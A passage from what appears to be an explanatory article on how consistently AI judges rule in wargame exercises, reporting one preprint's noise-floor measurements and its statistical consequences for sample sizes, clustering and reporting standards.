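It then added one to the roll for each argument for the action and subtracted one for each argument against, up to three either way, and added any bonus for resources. An action with a claimed chance of 60% had a target of 9. In one case, a roll of 10 with 2 added beat that target. Given the same action and roll, the model Gemini 3.1 Pro set its own target of 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

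Epstein kept the dice rolls fixed and repeated the rulings on the actions using four methods. The rigid method applied the rulebook. Under the semi-rigid method, an AI judge could adjust the rulebook's numbers within limits, and under the free method the judge set its own numbers. The fourth method took the median view of a panel of four models from different developers. He then repeated the semi-rigid and free rulings with two of the judges, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

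| Judge | Noise floor, semi-rigid | Noise floor, free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one judge with the other changed 7.7% of semi-rigid outcomes and 17.5% of free ones. That is only about three percentage points more than two identical judges with these noise floors would produce, and nine games are too few to be confident of the difference. Under free adjudication, rerunning the same judge changed almost as many outcomes as switching to another company's model.

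The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279, so an auditor who compared only the success rates would have seen almost no difference.

Epstein expected the panel's outcomes to change more often where its members disagreed most, but the correlation was only 0.02. Panel members could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Organisers therefore can't rely on AI judges to flag their own doubtful rulings.

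The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its author runs the consultancy that built the exercise and could profit from wider use of these methods. Claude drafted the text and wrote the analysis scripts, and a Claude model was one of the judges. The players followed a script, so a changed ruling never led anyone to play differently. Nobody has checked which rulings were right, so the results show how consistent the judges were in one exercise but not how accurate they were.

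The script also hid a weakness that matters for scoring advisers. Under the rulebook, an adviser could get a target of 2 for every action by claiming a 95% chance of success each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's semi-rigid targets followed the players' claims almost as closely (correlation −0.93), while the panel's hardly followed them (+0.09). A consistent adjudicator can reward this exploit every time. But an adjudicator can also be consistent without copying the claim, since Opus 5 had the lowest noise floor and kept the rulebook's target in only 16.4% of its semi-rigid rulings.

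Studies outside wargaming have also found inconsistency in AI judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges that compared pairs of answers reversed about 14% of their verdicts on average, but one of them reversed 56% on a single reasoning question. In one test in *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. The 14% and 61.3% figures are averages over many questions, and a wargame's outcome may depend on the kind of ruling that a judge makes least consistently.

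### What an inconsistent adjudicator costs

If each ruling has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the others, two rulings on the same game disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 15.9% therefore means e is about 0.087. A wrong ruling here is one that differs from the ruling the judge would usually give, which may itself be mistaken.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the effect on scores. When both kinds of error are equally likely, it becomes:

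visible success rate = (1 − 2e) × true success rate + e

A true rate of 70% appears as 66.5%, and a true rate of 50% stays at 50%. The observed drop is therefore about 16.5 points instead of 20, and detecting it takes about 136 games per condition.

| Adjudicator | Disagreement on a second ruling | Visible fall | Games per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 0% | 20.0 points | 90 |
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 2.9% | 19.4 | 96 |
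| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 6.1% | 18.7 | 104 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 13.5% | 17.1 | 127 |
| Opus 5, free | 15.9% | 16.5 | 136 |

The table assumes that one ruling decides each game, and that errors are equally likely in both directions and as common in the known game as in the variants. Epstein measured disagreement over single actions, and the result of a 42-action game may be more or less stable. Organisers should have their own adjudicator rule again on whole recorded games and count how often the winner changes. The table also assumes that 70% and 50% are the rates a perfectly consistent adjudicator would produce. If they come from a pilot with the same inconsistent adjudicator, they already include its errors, and 90 games are enough.

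Taking the majority of three independent rulings cuts the error rate from 8.7% to 2.1% and the number of games required from 136 to about 99. This is worthwhile when a ruling takes far fewer resources than a game. It doesn't help when a judge makes the same mistake every time.

Lee and colleagues also show how to correct the scores using a sample that people have checked. Reversing their formula turns a measured fall of 16.5 points back into one of 20, but it widens the margin of error in the same proportion, so the series needs just as many games. Checking the sample also takes a lot of work. In one of their examples, a margin of error of about five points either way required about 200 checked cases.

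The correction can mislead if the judge makes more mistakes in one condition than the other. Suppose an adviser succeeds in half its games under both sets of rules. In the known game, the judge correctly labels 95% of successes and 95% of failures, so the visible success rate is 50%. In an unfamiliar variant, it still labels 95% of failures correctly but only 75% of successes, so the visible rate drops to 40%, and the ten-point overfitting gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

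In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used AI judges to compare two language models. On biology questions, one judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Applying the same correction to both models in biology produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Wargame organisers who correct their scores should therefore have officers check separate samples of rulings from the known game and the variants.

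### Why games, not rulings, are the unit

Epstein's 378 rulings come from only nine games, and rulings within a game depend on each other, so he calculated his main margins of error by resampling whole games. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each complete run of a repeated game as one observation for the same reason.

The design effect measures how much information this dependence removes:

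design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of rulings in a game, and ρ is the correlation between rulings in the same game. With 42 rulings per game and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 3.05, so 378 rulings provide about as much information as 124 independent ones.

Repeated games in the same scenario tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than a game in a new scenario. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI programming, repeated each task 13 times and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4. With a design effect of 12.4, 13 repeats provide little more information than one.

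Organisers should spread their held-out games over many variants, because results within a variant are correlated. Suppose they can play 220 games and the correlation is 0.1. Five variants with 44 games each give about as much information as 42 independent games, while 44 variants with five games each give about as much as 157.

### Reading a gap against the reference plan

Suppose the adviser and the reference plan each play 200 known games and 200 held-out ones.

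| Plan | Known game | Held-out variants | Fall, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's plan | 70% | 58% | 12 points (3 to 21) |
| Reference plan | 50% | 44% | 6 points (−4 to 16) |
| Difference between the falls | | | 6 points (−7 to 20) |

The adviser's success rate really did fall, since the interval for the change excludes zero. But the last row shows that the variants may simply have been harder for both plans. The adviser has not passed either, because its success rate could have fallen by as much as 21 points, and the sponsor's limit is 20. These intervals treat the games as independent, so accounting for clustering within variants would make them wider.

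Showing that the adviser fell further than the reference plan takes about twice as many games in each condition. If the adviser falls from 70% to 50% and the reference plan stays at 50%, the test needs about 190 games in each of the four sets, or about 750 in total, with a perfectly consistent adjudicator. Gemini's semi-rigid rulings would raise that to about 216 per set.

### Counting the rulings behind a finding

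Epstein's exercise had produced four published findings. For each one, he counted the rulings it depended on and checked whether it still held under a different adjudicator.

| Published finding | Rulings it rests on | Games, rulebook | Games, first run of AI adjudicators | Games, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The players adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 9 | 8 to 9 |
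| The lab opens part of the incident to outside investigators | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 | 6 to 7 |
| The investigators name a weakness in their own evidence | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 |

The finding based on 190 rulings held in all nine games in every first run, while the one based on 15 changed whenever a judge ruled again. Epstein offers the link between the number of rulings and stability as a hypothesis. His table suggests that the number is only a rough guide, because the finding based on 11 rulings changed less than the one based on 15.

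Whoever analyses a scored series should also count the kinds of ruling its result depends on. Suppose Blue's plan to split Red wins 63 of 90 games, and each win depends on the umpire agreeing that 20 units are enough to cut Red in two. Random errors in the 90 rulings will partly cancel out, but if the umpire always overrates small blocking forces, every ruling contains the same mistake. An officer should check whether 20 units are enough before anyone plays more games.

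### A version for eight games and a version for hundreds

The smallest useful series has eight games with human players. They use the adviser's plan and the reference plan in two games each under the known rules and two games each under one held-out variant.

| | Eight human games | 880 AI-played games |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit search | Two outsiders with the full rules | People and software, repeated for each version of the adviser |
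| Held-out variants | One, aimed at the plan's main assumption | 44, with five games each for the adviser's plan and the reference plan |
| Noise floor | The umpires rule again on two recorded games | The judge rules again on a sample from each variant |
| Reasons | Two judges read every rationale | Judges read the rationales for surprising wins and a random sample |
| Independent check | A calculation on paper and an outside officer | A separate simulation |
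| What it can show | Which assumption to examine next | Whether the adviser's fall exceeds the reference plan's by about 20 points |

Eight games are too few to give a meaningful success rate. Even if a plan wins both known games and loses both held-out ones, chance would produce a split that extreme a third of the time. The organisers should use the games to find where events departed from the adviser's predictions, not to accept an adviser based on the scores.

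The larger series is practical only with AI players. If a human game takes ten people one day, eight games take 80 person-days and 880 games take 8,800, or about 40 years of one person's work. League and Dawson estimate that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, while human players need months to complete dozens.

In Epstein's judge calls, Opus 5 produced about 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per ruling, so 880 games with 42 rulings each would need about 111 million. Preparation may cost more than the computing. If each variant takes two person-days to write and test, 44 variants take 88 person-days, slightly more than playing all eight human games.

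An organisation that can run both AI-played and human games should start with the AI-played series and use its results to choose which assumption the human games will test. Human players may respond to the plan in ways that did not come up in the AI-played series.

### What the report should contain

Epstein proposes an eight-item adjudication statement for any evaluation that uses an AI judge. The table adapts it to a wargame.

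| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Method | Rigid, semi-rigid, free or panel, how far the judge may depart from the rules, and what happens when it is unsure |
| Judge | The exact model and version, its settings, and the software around it, or the umpires' names and experience |
| Instructions | The full judging instructions and the order in which the judge saw the moves |
| Agreement | How often a different judge rules differently, or how far panel members agree |
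| Judge's share | How much of the score depends on judgement and how much on facts a program can check |
| Human audit | How many rulings people checked, who they were, and how often they disagreed |
| Rulings behind each finding | The number of rulings that each main conclusion depends on |
| Noise floor | The share of outcomes that change when the same judge rules again |

Epstein admitted in his statement that he had not recorded the judges' exact versions or settings and had not done a human audit. Organisers should be equally frank about gaps in their records.

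The share of the score that depends on judgement limits how much a change of adjudicator can affect the total. If judgement accounts for 15 of 100 points, replacing the adjudicator can move the total by at most 15. A change of that size can still alter the ranking of two advisers whose scores are close.

The adjudication statement describes how the organisers scored the games, but not how much the adviser had fitted itself to them. A report on overfitting needs six more entries:

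- **Selection:** the auditor's record of the plans, versions and reruns compared.
- **Feedback:** what the adviser and its developer learned from held-out games, and how many times.
- **Gap:** the fall for both the adviser's plan and the reference plan, with confidence intervals, the number of variants and the worst result.
- **Open exploits:** every logged defect or disputed assumption that a winning plan depends on.
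- **Independent check:** the result in the second model, and the factors that both it and the game leave out.
- **Changes:** rule corrections during the series, replayed or missing games, and any block the sponsor overrode.

For the plan to split Red, the gap entry would list the plan's gap of 28.7 points over two held-out variants, the head-on attack's gap of zero, and the plan's worst result, a loss by 20 under the linear law. The entry on open exploits would record that nobody has yet checked on the ground how many units can fire at once.
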